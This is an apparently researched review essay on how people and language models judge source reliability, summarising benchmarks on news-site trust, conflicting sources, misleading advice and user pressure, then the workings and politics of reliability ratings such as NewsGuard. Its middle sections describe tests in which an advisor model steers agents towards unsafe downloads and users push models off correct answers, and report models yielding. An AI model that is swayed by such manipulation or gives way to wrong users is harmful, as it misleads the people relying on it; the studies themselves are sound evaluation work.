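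Reductionism's standard is hard to meet because nobody has personally checked more than a tiny share of what they believe, and a child has to learn a language from other people before checking much at all. Default trust, however, doesn't explain how a listener would notice a reason for doubt. Sperber and colleagues object that recognising such a reason already requires some vigilance. They prefer a model in which two processes run together, one interpreting a message as if it were trustworthy and the other assessing whether it is.

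Designers of a system that estimates trust face the same choice. An outcome-based method with a neutral prior is close to reductionism, because a source has to earn trust through reports that someone has checked. A prior above one half gives new sources some trust in advance, as Reid would. The adults in Schulz and colleagues' first experiment behaved as if they expected a new station's experts to be right about 60% of the time. Evidence then changed their minds about equally fast in either direction.

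### The parts to look for in a machine

People use several abilities to decide whom to believe, and a person can be good at one and poor at another. The same could be true of a language model or retrieval system, so each ability needs its own test.

| Ability | What a test could vary | What a vigilant system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a record | How many of a source's earlier reports were right | Adjust trust to the share of errors, without dismissing a source for one mistake |
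| Judging competence | Whether the topic falls within the source's expertise | Trust a pharmacist more about drugs than about engines |
| Judging motive | Whether the source gains if others believe the claim | Give less weight to a seller's praise than to a seller's criticism |
| Checking content | How well the claim and its supporting reasons fit other evidence | Revise both belief in the claim and trust in the source |
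| Remembering the source | The delay before a question, or news that discredits the source | Connect the claim to its source and lower belief if the source proves unreliable |

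## How well current language models weigh their sources

A simple way to test how much a model trusts a source is to tell it what the source says and measure how far its answer moves. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that uses this method. The model first answers a numerical question, such as what the ratio of pupils to teachers was in Haiti in 1984. It is then told what answer a certain news site gave and asked, "What do you think now?"

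The benchmark uses 132 real news sites, half above and half below a cut-off on an index that combines several published reliability ratings. Each half has equal numbers of obscure, moderately popular and very popular sites. The researchers produced each site's supposed answer by multiplying the true value by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between how far a model shifts its answer and how reliable the site is. Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, it ranged from about 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means reliability made no difference. Even an ideal model would score below 1, because the right shift also depends on how far the claim is from the model's own answer. The measure also pools questions whose answers differ greatly in size, which could hide a real effect.

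A second comparison avoids both problems by pairing sites that made the same claim about the same question. The more reliable site caused the larger shift in only 51% or 52% of these pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured truth discernment, which is high if a model moves further for claims that would reduce its error than for claims that would increase it. Suppose the true ratio is 60 pupils per teacher and the model estimates 50. The model should accept a claim of 60, which would remove its error of 10, and keep its estimate when given a claim of 30, which would add 20 to the error. The table shows five of the models.

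| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept after a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

Larger and newer models were generally better at recognising true claims and keeping correct answers, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can judge a claim by reasoning about it, whereas judging a site requires specific knowledge that training may not supply. Models also made better use of the sites' answers on sets of questions where they already knew more, so they benefited least on the sets where they most needed outside information.

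A site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both correlations were small (0.07 and 0.03). The researchers suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

The models had only the user's word for what the site said, but the results for two of them, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, stayed the same when the prompt stated that a web search had verified the quotation or presented it as a retrieved snippet. A more serious limitation is that the newest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025. Researchers have since tested later models, including two versions of GPT-6, on how they handle advice and pressure from users.

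### Judging a source and using the judgment

A model might respond weakly to a site's reliability because it misjudges the site or because it fails to act on an accurate judgment. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, and told them to adjust their answers more for more reliable sites.

The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside index, so they carried some information about the sites but were often wrong. The size of a model's shift had a correlation of 0.46 with its own rating. Some of the gap between 0.46 and 1 is legitimate, because the right shift also depends on the claim. But each model had just written down its rating and been told to use it, so it is reasonable to expect a closer match. Inaccurate ratings and a failure to use them fully both seem to contribute to the models'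 errors in weighing sources.

Asking for a rating raised source discernment to about 0.09. Telling models to treat the problem as Bayesian updating also raised it, but made them move too far and abandon more correct answers. Asking a model to check whether its original answer was right made it keep more of its correct answers, and asking it to reason step by step improved two measures of how well it responded to the truth of a claim. These instructions take little effort to use, but even the best result for source discernment is low.

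Models can judge the credibility of news outlets fairly well when asked directly. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of ordinary news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked the models whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. Choosing between "yes" and "no", Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave "yes" a probability of 99.8% for the *New York Times*, the highest of the eight outlets, and 1% for the *National Enquirer*, the lowest (log-odds of +6.3 and −4.6). Its ranking of the outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets, though the true figure is uncertain with so few outlets. The model rated the *Daily Mail* well above its outside rating.

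Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's name affected the model's verdict about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. "Yes" was at about 83% for a badly sourced article from a respected outlet, compared with about 27% for a well-sourced article from an outlet with a poor reputation. Across seven models, the ratio ranged from 0.4 to 3.4 and was above 1 for five.

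The model could detect the difference in sourcing. When it was asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, its answer depended almost entirely on the text rather than the outlet. Liao and Cao conclude that the outlet's name influences the model more than the evidence does. However, their main question was about the news source rather than the article, and one badly sourced article is limited evidence about a whole newspaper. Asking whether the article's main claim was true would be a fairer test of whether the name outweighs the evidence. Instructing the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the name's influence by 89%.

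An outlet's name had a large effect when models were asked about credibility, but in Learn2Discern it hardly affected how far models revised a number. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but it fits the finding that models only partly use the ratings they give.

### One source alone and two side by side

Models respond much more to sources when they have to choose between two of them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed about one detail, such as the person's nationality. The researchers recorded the probability a model gave each answer, first without sources and then with a source named above each table. If an answer's probability rose from 50% to 70% when its table was attributed to a government registry and the other table to a social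 media user, the model's preference for the registry would be 20 percentage points.

The sources were also invented, so the models could judge them only by type. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to social media users and private individuals, and the overall ranking put government agencies above newspapers. All 13 gave more weight to a table with any source than to one marked "No source available". The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which matches the effect of popularity in Learn2Discern.

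This ranking is compatible with the near-zero source discernment that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. The name of an invented registry shows what kind of source it is, but a name such as "The Herald" doesn't show whether a newspaper is reliable. A model could easily prefer a registry to an anonymous account and still be unable to rank 132 news sites. Schuster and colleagues also used facts the models could not know, while Learn2Discern set the claim against the model's own answer. Schuster and colleagues' method also detects small changes in probability, which may not change the number that a model writes down.

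The ranking also doesn't show that the models trust these sources the right amount, since an invented source has no true reliability to compare with. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference. Their fine-tuning method reduced this effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 73% of the original preferences.

When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the two conflicting details in more than half of cases, although they had too little information to decide between them. Adding sources made little difference to how often the models abstained. This suggests that models can compare sources without treating any of them as too weak to use.

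The SMeL test, which Ahdritz and Kleiman built around invented institutions, shows the same contrast within individual models. In the first task, a single untrustworthy document contained the answer to a question, and the prompt told the model to ignore such sources and say "I don't know" if it had nothing better. In the second, a reliable document contradicted the untrustworthy one. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from one document of each kind. The table gives the range of error rates for three models across the pairings of sources.

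| Model | Repeats a lone untrustworthy source | Gives the wrong answer when two sources conflict | Uses the untrustworthy source in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% | 20–79% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% | 5–67% |

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, usually chose the better of two conflicting sources, with an error rate of 8% or less in all but one pairing. But when only a rambling document of unknown origin contained an answer, o3 repeated that answer every time. Its results on summaries fell between these two, perhaps because the two documents contained different facts, so no contradiction drew attention to the bad source.

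Reasoning models did better overall, apparently because they could write down a judgment of each source and then use it, but they didn't always use the judgments they made. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that fan fiction is not a factual source, yet the finished summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that only the fan fiction had mentioned.

Error rates rose when Ahdritz and Kleiman replaced the synthetic documents with real news articles that they had edited to include a contradictory detail. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 20% to 29%. The articles from good and bad outlets were more alike in style than an encyclopedia entry and a forum post, which may have made them harder to tell apart. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be better at ignoring a bad source.

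### Sources declared to be unreliable

In these tests, a model has to work out how good a source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, made it easier by stating the source's accuracy. Their questions had four possible answers, and the prompt suggested one of them. The source was a predictor that was right with probability *r* and otherwise picked one of the three wrong answers at random. With four possible answers, the formula behind Singh's memory system implies that the suggestion should multiply the odds of that answer by

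$$\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At *r* = 0.25 (chance), the factor is 1, so the suggestion should have no effect. At *r* = 0.95, the factor is 57. At *r* = 0.05, it is about 0.16, so the model should give the suggested answer less probability, and at *r* = 0 it should rule that answer out.

In tests that sampled hundreds of answers to each question, two small models, Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion parameters and Gemma 4 E2B, moved *towards* the suggested answer on average at every stated accuracy, even 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the effect on the odds by 361, but it did so by only about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

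Both models could follow a negative hint if it was explicit. When told that a professor thought "the answer is not (X)", they moved away from X. They evidently failed to draw the same conclusion from a low accuracy figure. In experiments by Schulz and colleagues, adults learned, on average, to go against a news station that was usually wrong, though they learned this by seeing the right answers rather than by reading a percentage.

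Even a source described as "A malicious actor trying to mislead you" had a small positive effect on average, multiplying an answer's odds by about 1.6, which would raise a probability of 40% to about 51%. When the hint came from the user's dog, the odds increased at least sevenfold, which would raise the same 40% to about 83%. Explicit warnings not to trust a retrieved passage weakened its effect but didn't remove it.

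Guo and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for following hints in general. In a controlled experiment, they rewarded a very small model equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, and it learned to follow both. They could not check whether this happened to Qwen and Gemma. They also lacked the resources to sample larger models repeatedly, so the results may not apply to the models most people use.

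### Track records and fields of expertise

A model may use a source's record more easily than a percentage. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) set a test in an invented village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast each week whether the river would be high or low. The prompt included a twenty-week log in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10.

All six models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used the log, rating a new river forecast 16 to 41 points higher out of 100 when it came from the better forecaster. Keeping a Beta count for each forecaster, starting at 1 and 1, would put trust in them at 0.86 and 0.50, so the difference should be about 36 points if high and low water were equally likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest, at 38. Llama 3.3 (16) and GPT-5 (19) used the log less than they should have.

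Each man then gave his opinion about the causes of other events, such as whether a summer fever came from goat pens by the river or from the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the models gave natural explanations 18 to 30 more points when they came from the better forecaster, but spiritual explanations at most 6 more. For Llama, the forecaster's record made little difference to either kind of explanation.

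Limiting trust to a source's subject is sensible. Skill at forecasting a river may be weak evidence of knowing what causes fever, so the models may have extended the source's record too far, even though they didn't extend it to spirits. Part of the gap could also arise because the models assigned the spiritual claims a near-zero probability from the start. Guan therefore repeated the test with prompts that placed the model in a village where spirits exist. The gap remained in four of the five models and closed in Qwen, although most of these results rest on one response per prompt.

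The models' trust in the forecaster also depended on the method he claimed to use. They gave his natural explanations about 5 to 18 fewer points of extra credit when he attributed his forecasts to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, even though his record was the same. Citing the spirit gained him almost no extra credit on spiritual questions.

According to Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), models can use a method called Epistemic Context Learning to adjust their trust in other AI systems based on past interactions with them.

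Two of Guan's other studies gave models material that people had judged in earlier research. One used vague, nearly meaningless New-Age statements, attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. The people in Guan's sample, drawn from a study in 24 countries, rated the statements 4.3 out of 7 when they were attributed to the physicist and 3.7 when they were attributed to the spiritual leader. Guan tested each of the six models both as itself and in the role of particular participants. In 10 of these 12 combinations, the models rated the statements higher when they were attributed to the spiritual leader, and the other two were practically tied.

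When Guan rewrote the statements with words such as "entropy", the models favoured the scientist in 10 of the 12 combinations. The new statements were as empty as the originals, so the models seemed to respond to whether the speaker suited the vocabulary rather than whether the speaker was likely to be right. But Guan used only two statements of each kind.

The other study measured how confidence in a belief changes when a trusted expert can't explain it. When the expert called the explanation "a mystery", people lost 0.6 points of confidence on a seven-point scale in a religious belief and 1.1 in a scientific one. When models role-played the same people, their confidence fell by 1.0 to 1.6 points for the scientific belief but hardly changed for the religious one. The models had started with roughly the same beliefs as the participants but did not respond to the evidence in the same way.

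### Motives and advice

To judge a speaker's motives, a model has to work out what the speaker gains from being believed. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which models responded almost ideally to speakers' incentives in controlled settings, some of which came from experiments on people. The models did less well with realistic material such as online advertising.

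Robinson and colleagues tested whether models can tell good advice from bad while doing a task. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, had to choose links that led to a safe download, pick the best offer from several online listings, or select the right repair for faulty code. Another model, which had the solution, gave them advice that was meant to help in one condition and to steer them towards a worse choice in the other.

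Without advice, the models succeeded in about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and misleading advice lowered it to about 31%. Models that did well without advice didn't reliably resist misleading advice. It lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 percentage points when the model was choosing links but by only 10 when it was choosing code. There were 24 tasks in all, so the results for a single model on a single task are imprecise.

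The models could tell, to some extent, that the bad advice was bad. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave misleading advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice an average of +0.54. As with news sites, they did not reliably use this judgment when making their choice.

Robinson and colleagues therefore built a check that separates the two. One query extracts the action that the advisor recommends. A separate query, which doesn't see the advisor's argument, gives that action a value *v* between −1 and 1, and another chooses an action without any advice. The check treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the probability of such a value if the advisor is helpful and (1 − *v*)/2 as the probability if the advisor is malicious. With *λ* as the current trust in the advisor, Bayes' rule gives

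$$P(\text{helpful} \mid v) = \frac{(1+v)\lambda}{(1+v)\lambda + (1-v)(1-\lambda)}.$$

Trust then moves a fraction |*v*|/2 of the way towards this result. When the advisor and the model recommend different actions, the system follows the advisor only if trust is higher than the model's estimated success rate without advice.

The check raised success under misleading advice by 36 percentage points, to roughly 67%, but lowered it under helpful advice by 17 points, to roughly 74%. Both rates are close to the 71% that models achieved with no advisor. This follows from the formula. If trust starts at 0.5, one piece of advice with a positive value *v* raises it to 0.5 + *v*²/4. A model that succeeds 70% of the time alone would therefore need to value the advice above about 0.89 before following it. Because the task has only one decision, the advisor cannot build trust over several rounds.

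A sentence in the prompt warning that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative caused a similar loss when the advice was helpful (16 points) and a smaller gain when it was misleading (18 points). The Bayesian check is also a form of belief-based updating, so it would lower trust in a good advisor whose suggestions the model wrongly considered bad.

### Users who correct and users who mislead

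Users are sources too, and a model that never changes its answer for them can't benefit when they are right. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore tested how models respond to both correct and incorrect users. They asked seven models questions about law, health, science and other subjects, and kept those that a model answered consistently, whether correctly or incorrectly. A simulated user then pressed the model to change its answer, towards the correct one if the model had been wrong and towards an incorrect one if it had been right.

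Let *H* be the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and *F* the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong. The researchers combined them in a measure from signal detection theory,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *z* converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that gives way equally often in both cases scores 0, however stubborn or compliant it is. A model that gives way to 75% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong scores about 1.5. With 95% and 80% it would score only 0.8, even though it accepts more valid corrections.

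Two versions of GPT-6, Luna and Luna Pro, did best, scoring between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave way to a wrong user in at most a quarter of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9 and gave way to a wrong user in more than half of conversations. Llama 3.3 gave way at least 96% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the questions a model gets wrong may differ in difficulty from those it gets right. Still, GPT-6's results suggest that at least some newer models can tell a valid correction from a mistaken one.

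The users sometimes cited a textbook without saying what was in it. The book was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, but the models had no way to look it up. Five of the seven models, including both versions of GPT-6, were more likely to give in when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The citation also made four models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, but it made GPT-6 less likely to give in.

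Basta and colleagues also tested an instruction to change an answer only if the model's own re-examination or something it could check supported the change. When users claimed expertise, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave way to users who were wrong from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama gave way to users who were right from 99% to 38%. It made GPT-6 Luna less likely to change its answers but no better at telling users who were right from those who were wrong. Measuring only how often models abandoned correct answers would have made the instruction look successful.

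How readily a model gave way in an argument did not predict how it would behave when it could take actions. In another test, the models acted as customer-service agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including Llama, which had given way to almost everyone on factual questions. It seems much easier for a model to apply a clear rule and a trusted signal than to judge whether a user is right.

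### Developers' norms and the comparison with people

Developers have stated in general terms how models should treat unreliable sources. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be appropriately sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites, but may rely on a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions in web pages, files and tool outputs have no authority by default, and a model should treat them as information. This rule doesn't address reliability, so a model could follow it perfectly and still believe a false figure on a web page.

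Users seem to want more than this. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American chatbot users, and more than half agreed that a model should change its answer more for more reliable sources and for claims that bring it closer to the truth. More than half also agreed that a model should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it. Most said they would trust a model less if it failed to do these things.

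Few studies give people and models the same test. Where "none" appears in the table, no experiment described here does so, and the two columns of results come from different tasks.

| Part of vigilance | People | Models | Matched comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a record | Adults learn to follow a helpful source and go against a misleading one | Use a record shown in the prompt, but small models still move towards a source declared to be always wrong | None |
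| Judging competence | Find empty New-Age statements more credible from a scientist | Usually find them more credible from a spiritual leader; rank types of source, but barely separate good news sites from bad ones | Guan, with two statements |
| Judging motive | Discount misleading sources, but often miss a consistent slant | Do well in controlled tests and worse with advertising; often follow misleading advice | Controlled tests only |
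| Checking content | Lose confidence in both religious and scientific beliefs when an expert calls the explanation a mystery | Lose confidence mainly in scientific beliefs; newer models are better at recognising true claims | Guan, for the expert's answer only |
| Remembering the source | Often remember a claim after they stop using what they know about its source | Not tested here, because every prompt showed the source next to the claim | None |

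## Where reliability scores come from and how they go wrong

To test whether language models trust the right news sites, Ashkinaze and colleagues needed to know which sites were reliable, so they used an index that combines the ratings of several organisations. Anyone who labels training data or weights search results also needs reliability scores. They usually use scores that someone else produced, though few of these measure how often a source is right.

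### Who rates what

NewsGuard, a company founded by two journalists in 2018, rates whole outlets. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), puts the number of rated news sources at 38,742, including 12,765 websites. Analysts judge each site on nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes provably false information, corrects its errors and discloses its owners and funding. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, for a maximum of 100. Publishers can respond before the rating appears, senior staff check it, and a written "Nutrition Label" explains it.

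A site can lose points for hiding its owners even if every story is accurate. A score of 90 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the site's claims are true, and using 0.9 as its reliability in Bayes' rule would be a guess. NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies in machine-readable form since February 2023, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026). It also runs a chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 sources that its journalists have rated as generally reliable. The chatbot expanded in September 2026, according to *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

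Volunteers run Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for bias and credibility and writes a report on each. Schlichtkrull (2024) collected 6,709 of these reports for *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*. In a sample of 20, the reports most often covered an outlet's known biases, funding, remit, ownership and history of failed fact-checks.

Fact-checkers rate individual claims, and they choose ones that look doubtful. Suppose an outlet makes 1,000 claims, 20 of them false. Fact-checkers pick 30 suspicious claims and find that 15 are false. The outlet has failed half of its checks, although only 2% of its claims are false. The reliability scores that Hwang and colleagues took from fact-checks of two politicians and an account on X have this weakness, because they cover only the claims that somebody chose to check.

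Wikipedia's editors rate sources by discussing them. The English edition keeps a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability editors have discussed repeatedly. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2023 the list classed 184 web domains as generally reliable, 178 as generally unreliable, 125 as deprecated and 569 as blacklisted, with no consensus on another 137. The paper cites earlier research which found that references to non-authoritative sources, always below 1% of the total, declined notably after editors introduced the list in 2018.

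Most language editions have no such list, so D'Ignazi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a domain is reliable from how editors have treated it. The model uses 52 features of the edit history and none of the source's content. One of the most useful features is how long a domain stays in an article. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scored about 0.80 in the largest editions and 0.65 in mid-sized ones. Survival may be a weaker sign of reliability in a small edition, where a bad source can last for years because nobody has looked at it.

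Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's content to other organisations, offers AI developers similar signals. One of them, RevertRisk, estimates the probability that editors will undo an edit. In the company's example, an editor with 1,632 edits changed the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics and described the change as simplifying one table cell. RevertRisk gave the edit a 72% chance of being undone. The score predicts what other editors will do, and editors undo accurate changes too.

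Automatic quality classifiers can score every document in a web crawl. A developer chooses examples of good text and trains a program to recognise pages that resemble them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy. If a developer used them as reliability labels, a model could learn to trust a student from a rich district over one from a poor district who reported the same facts.

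### Why agreement between raters is not enough

The index that Ashkinaze and colleagues used comes from Lin and colleagues (2023), who compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. The sets mostly correlated highly. Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings and combined the sets into one score for each of 11,520 domains. The score is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the ratings that captures the most variation between domains.

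High agreement makes it unlikely that the ratings are mostly individual whim, but raters can agree because they make the same mistakes. Let rater *j*'s score for an outlet be

$$x_j = q + b + e_j,$$

where *q* is the outlet's actual reliability, *b* is an error that all the raters share and *e*<sub>*j*</sub> is the rater's own error. Suppose the three are unrelated, and *q* accounts for 50% of the variation in each rater's scores, *b* for 30% and *e*<sub>*j*</sub> for 20%. Any two raters then have a correlation of 0.8. A single rater's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with actual reliability, and the average of six raters has 0.77. Adding more raters could never raise this above 0.79, because averaging removes the individual errors and leaves the shared one.

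If *q* instead accounts for 10% of the variation and *b* for 70%, the raters agree exactly as well as before, but the correlation between their average and actual reliability is only 0.35. No one could distinguish these two cases using the ratings alone.

Raters could easily share errors, because they may apply the same conventions of professional journalism, rely on the same fact-checks or be swayed by an outlet's general reputation. Measuring these shared errors would require taking a random sample of each outlet's claims and checking which were true. This is outcome-based updating, and it takes much more work than filling in a form about corrections and ownership.

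### Ratings written by language models

Language models can rate the credibility of thousands of news outlets in an afternoon. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), Yang and Menczer collected ratings from nine models made by OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.50 with those of human experts. The models may agree more with each other because they trained on much of the same text. Larger models more often answered that they had too little information to rate an outlet, while smaller ones made more mistakes.

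Ashkinaze and colleagues found a slightly lower correlation with Lin's index, but a third of their sites were obscure, so the result isn't clearly worse. It does suggest that models' ratings are still a poor substitute for expert ratings where none exist.

In their default settings, all nine models that Yang and Menczer tested had a liberal bias in their ratings. When the researchers gave a model a partisan role, its ratings shifted strongly towards outlets on that side. The bias is measured against experts' ratings, however, so if those lean one way, the estimate for the models will be off by that amount.

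Models may do better when they judge an article's text than when they recall an outlet's reputation. Pratelli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, had a model and two human experts judge 340 Italian news articles on six criteria, including sensational language. The model agreed well with the experts on three of the six. But these criteria cover how an article is written, so a calm and balanced article could score well and still be wrong.

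### One score for several subjects

Even a perfectly measured average can mislead. Suppose an outlet is right 95% of the time on sport and 60% on medicine, and four-fifths of its claims are about sport and the rest are about medicine. Its overall reliability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. The table shows the probability a system should assign to a claim with a prior probability of 0.30 after the outlet asserts it, and the probability it would assign if it used the average.

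| Subject of the claim | Actual reliability | Correct posterior | Posterior using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

The system ends up too doubtful about sport and far too confident about medicine. The error grows when sources agree. If two such outlets independently made the same medical claim, its probability should rise to 0.49, but using the average score would raise it to 0.96. The outlet could also raise its average to 0.93 without improving its medical reporting, by expanding its sport coverage to 95% of its claims.

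Separate scores for each subject would fix this, but raters would have to check more claims. If they check 100 of the outlet's claims in the original proportions, 80 will be about sport and 20 about medicine. With a Beta(1,1) prior, the standard deviation would be about 0.03 for the overall estimate and 0.10 for medicine alone. A sensible compromise is to start each subject's score near the outlet's average and adjust it as raters check claims on that subject.

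### Old scores and missing scores

A reliability score adjusts slowly when an outlet changes. Suppose 90 of an outlet's first 100 checked claims were right, and then a new owner fires the editors and reliability drops to 0.60. If the score is the mean of a Beta distribution with a Beta(1, 1) prior, it would be 0.89 at the sale. It would take about 97 more checked claims to bring it down to 0.75, roughly halfway to the new level. Giving less weight to old results speeds up the adjustment but makes the score noisier.

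NewsGuard updates its ratings periodically and says more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after dealing with its raters. Some improvements, such as adding a page about ownership, could raise a score without making any story more accurate.

For training data, the score also has to match the date of the document. An article from 2019 needs the outlet's 2019 score, because the outlet may have changed since then. NewsGuard's labels include a history of each site's ratings, so a developer could match the dates, but not for documents written before 2018.

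Many sources have no score. Of 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's experiments, Media Bias/Fact Check had reports on 29, and nine of those were incomplete or lacked crucial information. The Wikipedia articles that D'Ignazi and colleagues collected cited 376,566 domains, while the English list of perennial sources has 1,193. The gap is much wider outside English. In the largest language editions, each topic they studied included on average 148 to 259 of the listed domains, compared with 16 to 35 in the smallest. Twelve other languages have their own lists, but these generally contain little. Sources that editors in one language have flagged as unreliable often remain in use in another.

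A system has to decide how to treat unrated sources. NewsGuard's chatbot leaves them out, which is safe for national news but could exclude the only newspaper that sends a reporter to a town's council meetings. Giving them all an average score would let in many unreliable ones. Raters are likely to reach well-known outlets first, so distrusting unrated sources partly means distrusting obscure ones. Language models already respond more to a site's popularity than to its reliability.

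### The dispute over NewsGuard

Scores have consequences for outlets, which is why some object to being rated at all. Advertisers buy space automatically on tens of thousands of websites at a time, and some use NewsGuard's ratings to avoid sites they don't want to fund. In May 2025, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018 as part of an investigation into whether advertisers and ad agencies had colluded to withhold advertising from certain publishers.

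That September, the FTC allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on the condition that Omnicom not deny advertising to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, except at a client's express direction (FTC, 2025). The order also covers "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting", which is what NewsGuard's ratings express, so NewsGuard calls it a blacklist. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026.

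In April 2026 the FTC alleged that, from 2018, the biggest advertising agencies had used trade associations to agree on a common "Brand Safety Floor". Sites with "misinformation" fell below it and risked losing all advertising. The FTC argued that this agreement stopped the agencies from competing by offering advertisers different standards. Its *Dentsu Complaint* says that NewsGuard markets "exclusion lists of untrustworthy sites" as a way to disrupt the income of misinformation publishers. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson denied that the demand for NewsGuard's records was retaliation. He wrote that it was one of seventeen outstanding demands in the same investigation, and that the other recipients had not engaged in the same speech as NewsGuard.

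NewsGuard argues that its ratings are journalistic opinions protected by the First Amendment, and that even if they were biased, the government may not use its powers to rebalance private opinion. In March 2025, a federal court dismissed a suit by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, ruling that the rating was protected opinion. NewsGuard also denies any bias, pointing out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the conservative *Washington Examiner* higher than the liberal *Daily Beast*.

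Conservative critics fault NewsGuard's ratings. Vazquez (2023) reported in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Sibarium objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources.

Neither the average nor the chosen pairs shows whether the ratings are biased. Biased raters would produce a 25-point gap, but so would fair raters if the right-leaning outlets in the comparison had broken the criteria more often. A better test would be to have people check a random sample of claims from outlets on both sides without knowing where each claim came from. If left-leaning outlets scored higher than right-leaning outlets with the same error rate, the critics would have a strong case, at least against using the scores as a measure of accuracy.

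The FTC withdrew its demand in April 2026, after three more agencies had accepted similar conditions. A judge then refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard appealed, and MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports its argument that the investigation restricts its speech by imposing a financial burden. The Tracker also reports that in August 2025 another judge had sided with Media Matters, a progressive group that had received a similar demand, and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation".

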